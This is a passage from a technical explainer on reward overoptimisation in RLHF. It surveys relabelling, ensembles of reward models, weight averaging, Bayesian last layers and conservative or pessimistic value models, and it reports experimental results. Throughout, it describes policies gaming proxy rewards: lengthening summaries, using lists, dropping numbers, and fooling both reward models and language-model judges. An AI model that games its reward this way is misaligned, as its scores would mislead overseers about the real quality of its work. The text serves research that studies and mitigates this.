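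Improving the reward model does not undo all the damage to a policy that has already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth. The policy's outputs had lost much of their variety, which limited what further training could improve.

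Engineers can restore an old copy of a policy, but they can't always undo what it has done. If a trading program ruins its owner, the outcome provides a very informative label, but too late to prevent the loss. People could judge a plan before anyone carries it out, but they would then be judging a prediction of its effects, which may be wrong or misleading.

### Misled labellers

New labels bring U closer to the labellers' judgements, but they don't bring those judgements closer to V. As U improves in this way, searching for high U becomes more effective at finding options that labellers would score highly, including ones they overrate.

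*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo that illustrates this with images. They used adversarial training to make classifiers resist small changes to an image, then searched for larger changes that altered the classifiers' answers. Those changes also altered the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes were less than a quarter of the usual difference between two photographs, and random changes of the same size had no effect. The attacks also worked on people because adversarial training had made the classifiers more like human observers.

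Labellers with more time would probably make fewer mistakes, but an optimiser may also find errors more persuasive than these. Using language models as labellers doesn't remove the problem. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiment, Llama 405B recognised only 24% of the attacks on one reward model as errors, while people recognised 83%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Llama had to give the same verdict when the order of the responses was reversed. Still, the researchers warn that the same responses may fool both the reward model and judges like Llama.

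*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which one language model repeatedly revises its work to score better with another, and the scores rise while true quality falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the judge and the policy may develop the same blind spots if engineers update them together.

### Approval as an independent test

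Garrabrant worries that optimising against a model of human approval stops approval from being an independent test. In the earlier rocket example, suppose a program proposes designs to meet a written specification, and one in ten would work. An engineer approves 90% of the working designs and 10% of the others. Her approval then raises the chance that a design works from 10% to 50%.

Now suppose the program also searches for designs that an accurate model of the engineer would approve. She approves everything it shows her, so her approval provides no further evidence. If the program draws designs at random until the model approves one, half of the results still work, because the model has already filtered out the designs she would reject. A stronger search might find features that impress her without helping the rocket fly, and the share of working designs could then fall well below half.

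Keeping the engineer out of the search doesn't fully protect the test. If only one design in 10,000 works and she wrongly approves 1% of the rest, fewer than 1% of the designs she approves will work. She would reject about a hundred designs before approving one, though, which would probably make her suspect a problem with the specification. She would get no such warning if a program had already optimised the designs for her approval.

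Repeated relabelling similarly makes people's approval weak evidence that the policy is good, because the policy maximises U, which was trained on the same people's judgements.

A better final test uses information that never entered training, such as the actual position of a drawer or a slower check by independent experts. The test remains independent only if engineers don't keep retraining the system until it passes.

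## Ensembles of reward models

New labels reveal errors in U, but people have to supply them. An ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models, can give some warning of error without new labels. Members trained on the same comparisons tend to agree about responses like those in the data, because the labels constrain their scores there. On unfamiliar responses, their scores depend more on accidents of training, such as the random weights each member started with. Disagreement between members is therefore a sign that the scores are uncertain.

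GARDO and *AERO*, described earlier, use this sign. Most work on ensembles instead combines the members' scores into a single reward and optimises a policy against it.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three such rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*:

- Mean: the average of the members' scores.
- Minimum: the lowest score that any member gives.
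- Variance penalty: the average minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ is a number the engineer chooses.

Suppose four members score a response at 1 and a fifth mistakenly scores it at 11. The mean is 3, so the policy can still gain by exploiting the fifth member. The minimum is 1, and it overrates a response only if every member does. Subtracting the variance penalty from the mean, with λ = 0.1, gives 1.4.

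The two pessimistic rules need the members' scores to be on a common scale. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it fixes only the differences between each member's scores. If one of two members scores everything ten points higher than the other, the minimum always comes from the lower-scoring member, and the ensemble is no better than that member alone. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because a constant shift doesn't change its ranking of responses.

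### The first experiment with language models

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao's gold-model experiment. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, 25% of the labels were flipped at random, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. The researchers trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with the same settings. The members differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

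They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats) and 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than single reward models reached on average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

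In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

Pessimism probably helped by steering the policy away from responses that some ensemble members overrated and others didn't. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained against their mean, but only about 20% when training also penalised that variance.

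Ensembles also helped when the proxies were larger or had more data, so their benefit adds to the gains from size and data. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

The experiment's randomly flipped labels made the test easier for ensembles, because random errors don't favour any particular kind of response. A tired labeller who keeps choosing the longer answer would teach every member the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences collected from people and reached a more negative conclusion.

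### One formula for all three rules

Coste and colleagues chose their rules because similar ones had worked elsewhere in machine learning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula. They treat the reward r for a response as uncertain and replace it with

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the possible values of r. For an ensemble, these are the members' scores. A smaller β makes the result more pessimistic.

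The formula gives the lowest total that an imaginary adversary can reach by reweighting the members to make the response look bad. The total is the weighted score plus a penalty of β times the KL divergence of the new weights from equal ones. The adversary reaches this minimum by multiplying each member's weight by e^(−r/β), where r is that member's score, and rescaling.

If eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a response at 1 and two score it at −1, the mean is 0.6. With β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low-scoring members from 20% to 65%, which lowers the weighted score to −0.30. Adding the penalty of 0.47 for changing the weights gives a result of about 0.18. With β = 0.2, the low-scoring members get nearly all the weight, so the weighted score is almost −1. The penalty is 0.32, and the result is about −0.68.

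The three rules follow from the formula in different ways:

- As β grows without limit, any reweighting becomes too expensive and the result approaches the mean.
- As β shrinks to zero, reweighting becomes free. The adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum.
- If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β) exactly. This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

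The table compares the formula with this last version of the variance penalty for the ensemble of ten.

| β | Formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −1.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At β = 0.2 the variance penalty gives a score below that of every member, which the formula never does. Using the penalty amounts to assuming that rewards are normally distributed, and a normal distribution with this mean and variance puts some probability on rewards well below −1. These figures use the sum of squared deviations divided by K − 1, where K is the number of members, as Hahami and colleagues do. Dividing by K, as Coste and colleagues did, gives exactly −1.00 at β = 0.2, but the result still falls below −1 for any smaller β.

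Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is imprecise, with a typical error of 71% of the true variance for five members and normally distributed scores.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty (written τ in earlier sections), so that engineers don't have to tune λ separately. The earlier experiment by Coste and colleagues makes this look doubtful. A KL weight of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in the reinforcement learning runs where they tracked the variance. Hahami and colleagues allow for two separate coefficients, and they suggest that a tuned λ may be compensating for ensemble members whose disagreement is a poor measure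 of their error. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this suggestion.

The formula also shows that pessimism is a choice. Hahami and colleagues instead derive β log E[exp(r/β)] by treating the policy as the result of Bayesian inference, with no adversary. Uncertainty then raises the score, to 0.81 in the example with β = 1. The theoretical argument for pessimism depends on what happens when a policy searches for errors.

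### What shared errors do to an ensemble

All these rules depend on members making different mistakes. Suppose each member's error on a response has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of the covariances over all K² ordered pairs of members, divided by K². In K of these pairs a member is matched with itself, which contributes σ². The other K(K − 1) pairs contribute ρσ² each. The average error therefore has variance

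σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Adding members reduces only the second term. The expected variance among the members' scores is (1 − ρ)σ², so the shared part of the error produces no disagreement.

The table applies this to the earlier example of the optimiser's curse, in which 100 equally good options had errors of variance 1 and the highest score was 2.5 too high on average. The last two columns show this average overestimate when each option's score is the mean of an ensemble.

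| Correlation ρ | Variance among members | Error variance left, 5 members | Error variance left, 100 members | Highest score too high by, 5 members | Highest score too high by, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of a hundred members is hardly more accurate than a single member. The ensemble can also seem more accurate than it is. Suppose each member has a typical error of 1. An engineer who assumed that five members were independent, and used their disagreement to estimate the typical error of their average, would get about 0.14, when it is really 0.96.

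By the same formula, nine members with a correlation of about 0.44 reduce the error variance only as much as two independent ones would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a paper on panels of language-model judges.

Pessimistic aggregation can't correct a shared error either. If the error adds 3 points to every member's score for a response, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised mean all rise by 3 points.

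Such methods need to assume that the expected size of the error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty, as Singha (2026) states in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha's method reduces the reward when several value estimates disagree or when annotators do, and it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated grid worlds. The annotators were simulated too, so the result is weak evidence on whether the assumption holds for human judgements.

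### Different pretraining

Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained language model may also share its blind spots. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they read. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

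The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. Accuracy averaged 71.4% for the largest models on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed on optimised outputs. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. When one model picked the best of n outputs, models that shared its pretraining scored the winner higher than models that didn't. Larger models showed the same gap.

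Reinforcement learning made the members' rankings of the policy's summaries less correlated as training continued, especially with a weak KL penalty and between members with different pretraining. The argument for ensembles predicts this growing disagreement, which means that some of the errors a policy exploits are specific to individual models.

The researchers compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a pretrain ensemble started from different pretrained models, while those of a fine-tune ensemble started from the same one, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. The table shows how often the best-of-n summary beat an ordinary summary from the same policy, for the largest reward models and the mean rule. The researchers used a still larger reward model as the judge.

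| Reward used for selection | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3 |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0 |

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately improved on a single model by more than twice as much as ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. A fine-tune ensemble takes much less compute to build, though, because it needs only one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could build on them.

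The mean was usually the best rule or close to it in these experiments, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This seems to contradict the earlier result, possibly because best-of-n here used at most 64 draws, or about 3.2 nats, which is too little optimisation pressure to expose the mean's weakness. The more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

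Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. The judge's scores eventually fell for many policies trained with single reward models or fine-tune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, they fell only when the members were the smallest size.

That judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a large language model that had not been trained on that data. Ensembles still beat single models in PaLM 2's ratings, but those ratings showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge's had. A judge trained on the same preferences as an ensemble can thus make the ensemble look safer than it is.

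### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for bad habits that a pretrain ensemble failed to prevent, and found five:

- On a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
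- On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became very short.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers.

The last two habits are easy to understand, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Every ensemble member rewarded them, and ensembles helped only slightly on this task, whether or not their members shared the same pretraining.

A small preference in the data can become a large error. For example, people slightly preferred somewhat longer Reddit summaries. Suppose five ensemble members have learned this and give 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence, although only the first three extra sentences help. At ten extra sentences, their scores range from 8 to 12. The members disagree more as the summary grows, but the minimum score still rises by 0.8 with every sentence, so the policy is always rewarded for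 adding another. With a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, the score starts to fall only after 50 extra sentences.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same pattern in the same direction. They suggest using methods that explicitly account for how far a response is from the data.

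Members from entirely different sources may share fewer errors, but *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that this diversity wasn't enough either. In one experiment, a language model learned to solve GSM8K mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. Its reward was the average log probability that four models gave to the word "Yes" when judging a solution. These were the model in training and fixed models from three other families, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral.

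The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment tested only the mean, so a more pessimistic rule might have done better. One of the four judges was also the model being trained, so its judgements could change along with its solutions.

### Shared backbones

A full ensemble of five needs about five times the memory and computing time of one reward model. Some versions need less because their members share most of the network, called the backbone, and differ only in the final layer, or head. The backbone turns a response into a list of numbers, called features, which each head combines into a score.

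Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a reward model with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores. The reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. When the policy was optimised against a single reward model, its gold score rose and then fell. With the three-headed model, the policy scored higher, about as high as with a full ensemble of three. The three-headed model also needed only one pass through the preference data, while the full ensemble had three.

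The comparison with a full ensemble is weaker than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues used a three-member ensemble because they understood earlier work to have found no benefit from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four members. The instructions came from the same fairly simple dataset that Coste and colleagues used, and many had only one correct answer.

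Heads on a shared backbone can differ only in how they weight its features. If the backbone gives a good response and a bad one the same features, every head scores them equally. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study of summaries, in which Gleave and Irving found that using several heads on one backbone improved calibration, but that the heads' disagreement was only weakly related to the model's errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was responsible, and the later comparison of pretraining seeds supports this.

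Some designs fall between separate heads and separate models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison found that ensembles of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. An adapter adds a small set of trainable weights to many layers of a frozen network, so members can differ in the features they compute as well as in how they combine them. *UMM-RM* also describes reward models built as mixtures of experts, which send each response to a few specialised parts of a network. These can represent more varied preferences but are generally slower to run.

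### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) merges the ensemble's members into one model by averaging their weights, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single reward model.

1. Start several reward models from the same pretrained language model.
2. Fine-tune each one on the same comparisons, with different settings and a different order of examples. The starting points can also come from different stages of an earlier fine-tuning run.
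3. Average each weight across all the models.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network, because the same weight can have a different role in each. It works here because the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models' weights close enough together. In tests on summaries from other policies, the merged model was at least as accurate as the two original models were on average.

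Averaging weights also filters out patterns that only some of the models learned. In a simplified two-layer model, suppose each fine-tuning run learns to use a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's influence proportional to p. Averaging the weights multiplies the feature's weights by p in both the layer that detects it and the layer that uses it, so its influence is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then has 81 times the influence of one that 10% learn, compared with 9 times when the scores are averaged.

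Features that only a few runs learn often come from quirks of particular training examples. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, averaging the models' weights reproduced fewer of the false labels than averaging their scores did, and was more accurate on summaries unlike the training data.

Their reinforcement learning experiments were on summarisation. A large language model supplied the preference labels and later judged the summaries. The policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten reward models delayed the fall in the gold score further but didn't raise its peak.

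To save computing time, the researchers compared WARM only with two-member ensembles that averaged their members' scores. The result therefore doesn't show that weight averaging is better than a pessimistic ensemble of five reward models.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge two disadvantages of merging. The members must share their pretraining, so engineers can't use the most effective source of variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Merging also leaves a single model, so there is no disagreement between members to show that a score is uncertain. They add that if every member mainly rewards length, the merged model will probably do the same. This matches the calculation with p, in which a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence.

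### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer estimates uncertainty with only one network. It keeps a normal distribution over the final layer's weights, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, instead of a single set of weights. For a response with the feature list h, the score is normally distributed with mean m·h and variance hᵀΣh. Hahami and colleagues find this attractive because the variance penalty then matches their formula exactly. The extra computation for each response is one matrix-vector multiplication.

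The variance depends on which features the data cover. In a simplified version with numerical ratings, suppose there are two features, and each weight starts with a variance of 1. People rate 99 responses that have the first feature at strength 1 and lack the second, with noise of variance 1 in each rating. The variance of the first weight falls to 0.01, and the second stays at 1. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.01 for a new response that has only the first feature and 1 for one that has only the second.

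This method comes closer to measuring distance from the data, as Eisenstein and colleagues recommended, but it measures that distance in the backbone's features. A strange response with ordinary features therefore receives almost no penalty. The method also fails to detect consistent mistakes by the labellers. If they overrated all 99 responses because of the first feature, the model would give that feature too high a weight, with almost no uncertainty.

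Hahami and colleagues describe this kind of model but report no experiments on it. They warn that training on simple choices can make its uncertainty unreliable, because an option that people prefer to its alternative 51% of the time and one that they prefer 99% of the time may each enter the data as a single win. They suggest collecting a confidence rating with each label, which a language model acting as the labeller can easily provide.

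## Training the value model to underestimate unfamiliar options

Engineers can train the value model itself to give low scores to unfamiliar options, instead of subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Both approaches aim for a function, U_low, that never exceeds V. Maximising such a function requires much less of the data than maximising an ordinary proxy.

### Why underestimating helps

Let y* be the best option and ŷ the option with the highest U_low. Then

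V(ŷ) ≥ U_low(ŷ) ≥ U_low(y*)

The first step holds because U_low never exceeds V, and the second because no option has a higher U_low than ŷ. So

regret ≤ V(y*) − U_low(y*)

The limit here depends only on how much the model underestimates the best option, whereas with an ordinary proxy it also depends on how much the proxy overrates the chosen option. The data have to cover some good options well, but they can leave out any number of bad ones, including harmful chatbot answers in any odd style. The chi-squared penalty gave a guarantee of this kind for policies.

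The argument still holds if we replace the best option with any other option c, so V(ŷ) ≥ U_low(c) for every option. The agent's choice is therefore worth at least the highest score.

Suppose values lie between 0 and 1. A familiar plan has an estimated value of 0.80, give or take 0.05, and an unfamiliar plan has an estimate of 1.00, give or take 0.90. Their lower limits are 0.75 and 0.10, so the agent picks the familiar plan. It gets at least 0.75, so it misses out on at most 0.25, even if the unfamiliar plan was worth 1.

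The guarantee is useful only if U_low is close to V for some good option. A function that equals −1,000 everywhere never exceeds V, but it gives an agent no basis for choosing between options. The limit can also be higher than the actual regret. If U_low is ten points below V for every option, the formula gives a limit of 10, although the agent picks the best option and its regret is zero.

### Conservative objective models

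Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a U_low for design problems in which engineers have only a fixed set of past measurements. The method looks for designs that the model overrates and pushes their scores down:

1. Take a batch of designs from the data, with their measured values.
2. Starting from each design, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current U. The endpoints are designs that U probably overrates.
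3. Adjust the network's weights to predict the measured values, lower the scores of the endpoints and raise the scores of the designs in the data.
4. Repeat with the updated network.

The loss for the third step is

½ · average of (U(x) − y)² over the data + α · (average U at the endpoints − average U over the data)

where y is the measured value of design x and α sets the degree of pessimism. Raising the scores of the data keeps the network from underrating familiar designs along with the endpoints. After training, the program starts from the best design in the data and takes 50 steps uphill on the finished U. It uses the same number of steps as in training so that the search stays where the network has learned to be cautious.

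The effect of the loss is easiest to see if U is a table with a separate entry for each option. Let D(x) be the share of the data that option x makes up, let μ(x) be its share of the endpoints, and suppose the measurements are exact. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

U(x) = V(x) − α · (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

An option's score falls in proportion to how much more often the search produces it than it appears in the data. In Gans's example, outputs A and B each make up 49% of the data and C makes up 2%. If every search ends at C and α is 0.01, C's score is 0.49 below its true value of 0.4. The scores of A and B are each 0.01 too high, so this U isn't a lower bound for every option. Averaged over the endpoints, though, it is too low by α(M − 1), where M is the average of μ(x)/D(x) over them and is never below 1.

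In the table, training could lower the score of an option missing from the data without limit. But a network can't change one option's score without changing the scores of similar options, and Trabucco and colleagues also adjust α during training. They raise it while the endpoints' average score exceeds the data's average by more than a fixed margin τ, and lower it otherwise.

The paper's theorem about networks likewise gives a lower bound only on average over the endpoints, although the introduction describes the models as never overestimating designs near the data. The theorem assumes that α is large enough, that V is Lipschitz, and that U can be considerably steeper than V. It also treats the network as so wide that each training step changes its outputs almost linearly. The regret bound requires more than an average bound, because U must not exceed V at the particular design the agent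 chooses. It also depends on how far U underrates the best design, which the theorem doesn't limit.

### The parallel with conservative Q-learning

Trabucco and colleagues adapted their loss from conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues developed in 2020 for reinforcement learning from fixed data. In Q-learning, an agent learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. The usual training target for Q is the immediate reward plus the Q-value of the policy's next action.

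Overestimates are especially harmful here because they spread. If Q overestimates the value of an action that never appears in the data, the error enters the target for the previous situation, then the one before that. An overestimate of 0.1 at every step can build up to 10 if the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step. An agent that learns from fixed data can't discover the error by trying the action, as an agent acting in the world would.

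Conservative Q-learning adds the same two terms to the loss. It lowers Q for actions that the current policy favours and raises Q for actions in the data. If Q is a table, each update sets Q(s, a) to its usual target minus

α · (π(a)/D(a) − 1)

where π(a) and D(a) are the probabilities of the action in that situation under the policy and in the data. This is the formula for designs with the policy's actions in place of the endpoints. Trabucco and colleagues reuse part of the Q-learning proof for their own theorem. Their problem is simpler, since every design in the data has a measured value and errors have no chain of targets to travel along.

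### Results on designs

Trabucco and colleagues tested their conservative models on seven Design-Bench problems, proposing 128 designs for each. On a normalised scale, the best design for each problem scored 0.985 on average, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent on one network. Gradient ascent on an ensemble scored 0.852 using the mean prediction and 0.829 using the minimum. The conservative models also kept their performance when the search ran longer, whereas plain gradient ascent soon got worse.

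The median design shows more clearly where caution helps. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Problem | Best design in the data | Plain ascent, median | Conservative model, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA that raises gene expression | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Body of a four-legged "ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
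| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller of a hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

On the three robot problems, plain ascent mostly produced failures, and the conservative model prevented much of the damage. Plain ascent worked well on the superconductor and protein-binding problems, where the conservative model produced smaller gains. Its median superconductor was slightly worse than the best one already in the data.

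Newer methods lead the comparisons published in 2026, though in each case the winning method's inventors ran the comparison. Conservative objective models are now a standard baseline, for instance in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 25 methods on five Design-Bench problems. The best average rank, 3.1, went to their own method, which arranges past designs into sequences of steady improvement and trains a generative model to continue them.

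Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* that a model trained to rank designs outperformed twenty existing methods. They argue that optimisation depends on ranking designs correctly and much less on predicting their exact values. If two designs differ by γ in true value, a model can reverse their order only if its errors on them differ by at least γ. This fits the case above, where U_low was ten points too low everywhere and did no harm.

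### Penalising responses that a predictor finds strange

Applying the same idea to language models requires a way to tell which responses are unfamiliar. In curiosity-driven exploration, an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations that a trained predictor gets wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also uses a predictor's errors to detect unfamiliar responses, but replaces the bonus with a penalty.

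A reward model represents each response internally as a list of numbers. The researchers train a second, smaller network to predict that list, using ordinary responses from the reference policy. The predictor tends to be accurate on responses like these and less accurate on strange ones. They then choose among n responses by

U(y) − λ · (squared prediction error)

after putting both quantities on a common scale. The method needs no new human labels, and computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward.

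In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions with known answers, and an OpenAssistant reward model chose among its responses. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K training questions. The table gives accuracy (%) at the best value of n and at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, best n | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, best n | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
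|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But choosing the least surprising response, with no reward model, also beat the reward model on every test, and it was the best of the three methods on the two harder tests. Much of the benefit therefore comes from preferring typical answers. That preference helps when the policy usually gets the question right, but it would favour poor answers on a task where the policy's usual answer is poor.

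Yu and colleagues found that larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error of small ones, but made selection less accurate. At n = 512, accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2% with the larger predictors and 81.3% to 82.2% with the small ones. A predictor that generalises well is also accurate on unfamiliar responses, so it fails to flag them. Accuracy was also lower when the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, never rising above 74.9% at n = 512.

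The theory covers a much simpler setting, in which each response is a list of normally distributed numbers and V is a weighted sum of them. U matches V along a few familiar directions and adds an error along the others. If the penalty measures how far a response extends in the unfamiliar directions, and λ is large enough, U minus the penalty is a lower bound on V, apart from a small measurement error. The regret relative to the best of the n responses is then at most about λ times the average distance in those directions, however large n becomes.

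In this setting, ordinary best-of-n achieves only a fixed fraction of the possible gain, 1/√(1 + Var(X)/Var(V)), which is 71% when the two variances are equal. The possible gain grows with n, so the amount lost does too, and a cautious value model does better once n is large enough.

The theory assumes that the errors are normal and independent of V. Under that assumption, V never falls under ordinary best-of-n, so the theory can't explain the decline in the experiments. It also assumes that V doesn't depend on the unfamiliar directions, so no response can be better because it is new. The proof that a predictor can measure distance in those directions applies to linear networks and to two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained.

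### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model itself, with a method they call PET. It resembles conservative objective models, but it finds overrated responses by best-of-n instead of gradient ascent, and it fits comparisons instead of measured values. Starting from an ordinary reward model, it minimises

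(average U of best-of-n responses − average U of the reference policy's responses) + β · (loss on the comparisons)

The first part lowers the scores of whatever the current model would select. The second keeps the model's scores consistent with the human comparisons, and a larger β makes the model less pessimistic.

Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and had a 32-billion-parameter language model compare the summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-64 sampling won 39.2% of these comparisons when it used the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% when it used the ordinary one. The researchers then trained policies by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty.

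| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one, even though the policy moved very far from its starting point. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. But the final win rate with the pessimistic model was only 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training and a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it.

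In a second task, policies had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The true reward was known, because the same language model labelled the comparisons and scored the results. The policy trained with the pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with the penalty and 95.0 for direct preference optimisation. This is better evidence than the summary results, though the task is easy and the starting policy already scored 89.6.

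The theorem behind the method guarantees that best-of-n with the pessimistic model does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward model whose choices the data cover. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the network can represent their true reward exactly. The bound on regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, but it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where rewards lie between −R and R. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak for datasets of ordinary size. The theorem also doesn't cover the policies trained by reinforcement learning, which gave the most striking results.

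### Good options that look unfamiliar

A pessimistic agent passes up good options when it has too little data to confirm that they are good. In the earlier example, it rejects the plan with an estimate of 1.00, give or take 0.90, even if the plan is excellent. This loss also appears in practice, both in the superconductor results and in the fall from 40.8% to 36.0% when Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty to a reward model that was already pessimistic.

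Even a cleverer method cannot always avoid this loss using the same data. Qian and colleagues review proofs by Balkanski and Singer about functions that are easy to learn on average and easy to minimise if you can check their values at chosen points. One class consists of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Given any reasonable number of random samples, no algorithm can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. An algorithm can learn the function's value at almost every point from the samples, but not the few features that determine where the minimum lies.

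Lyu and colleagues find that when the best designs are far enough from the data, no method that uses only the data can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. The exception is a method that stays within the data, but it would never find those designs.

### How much to subtract

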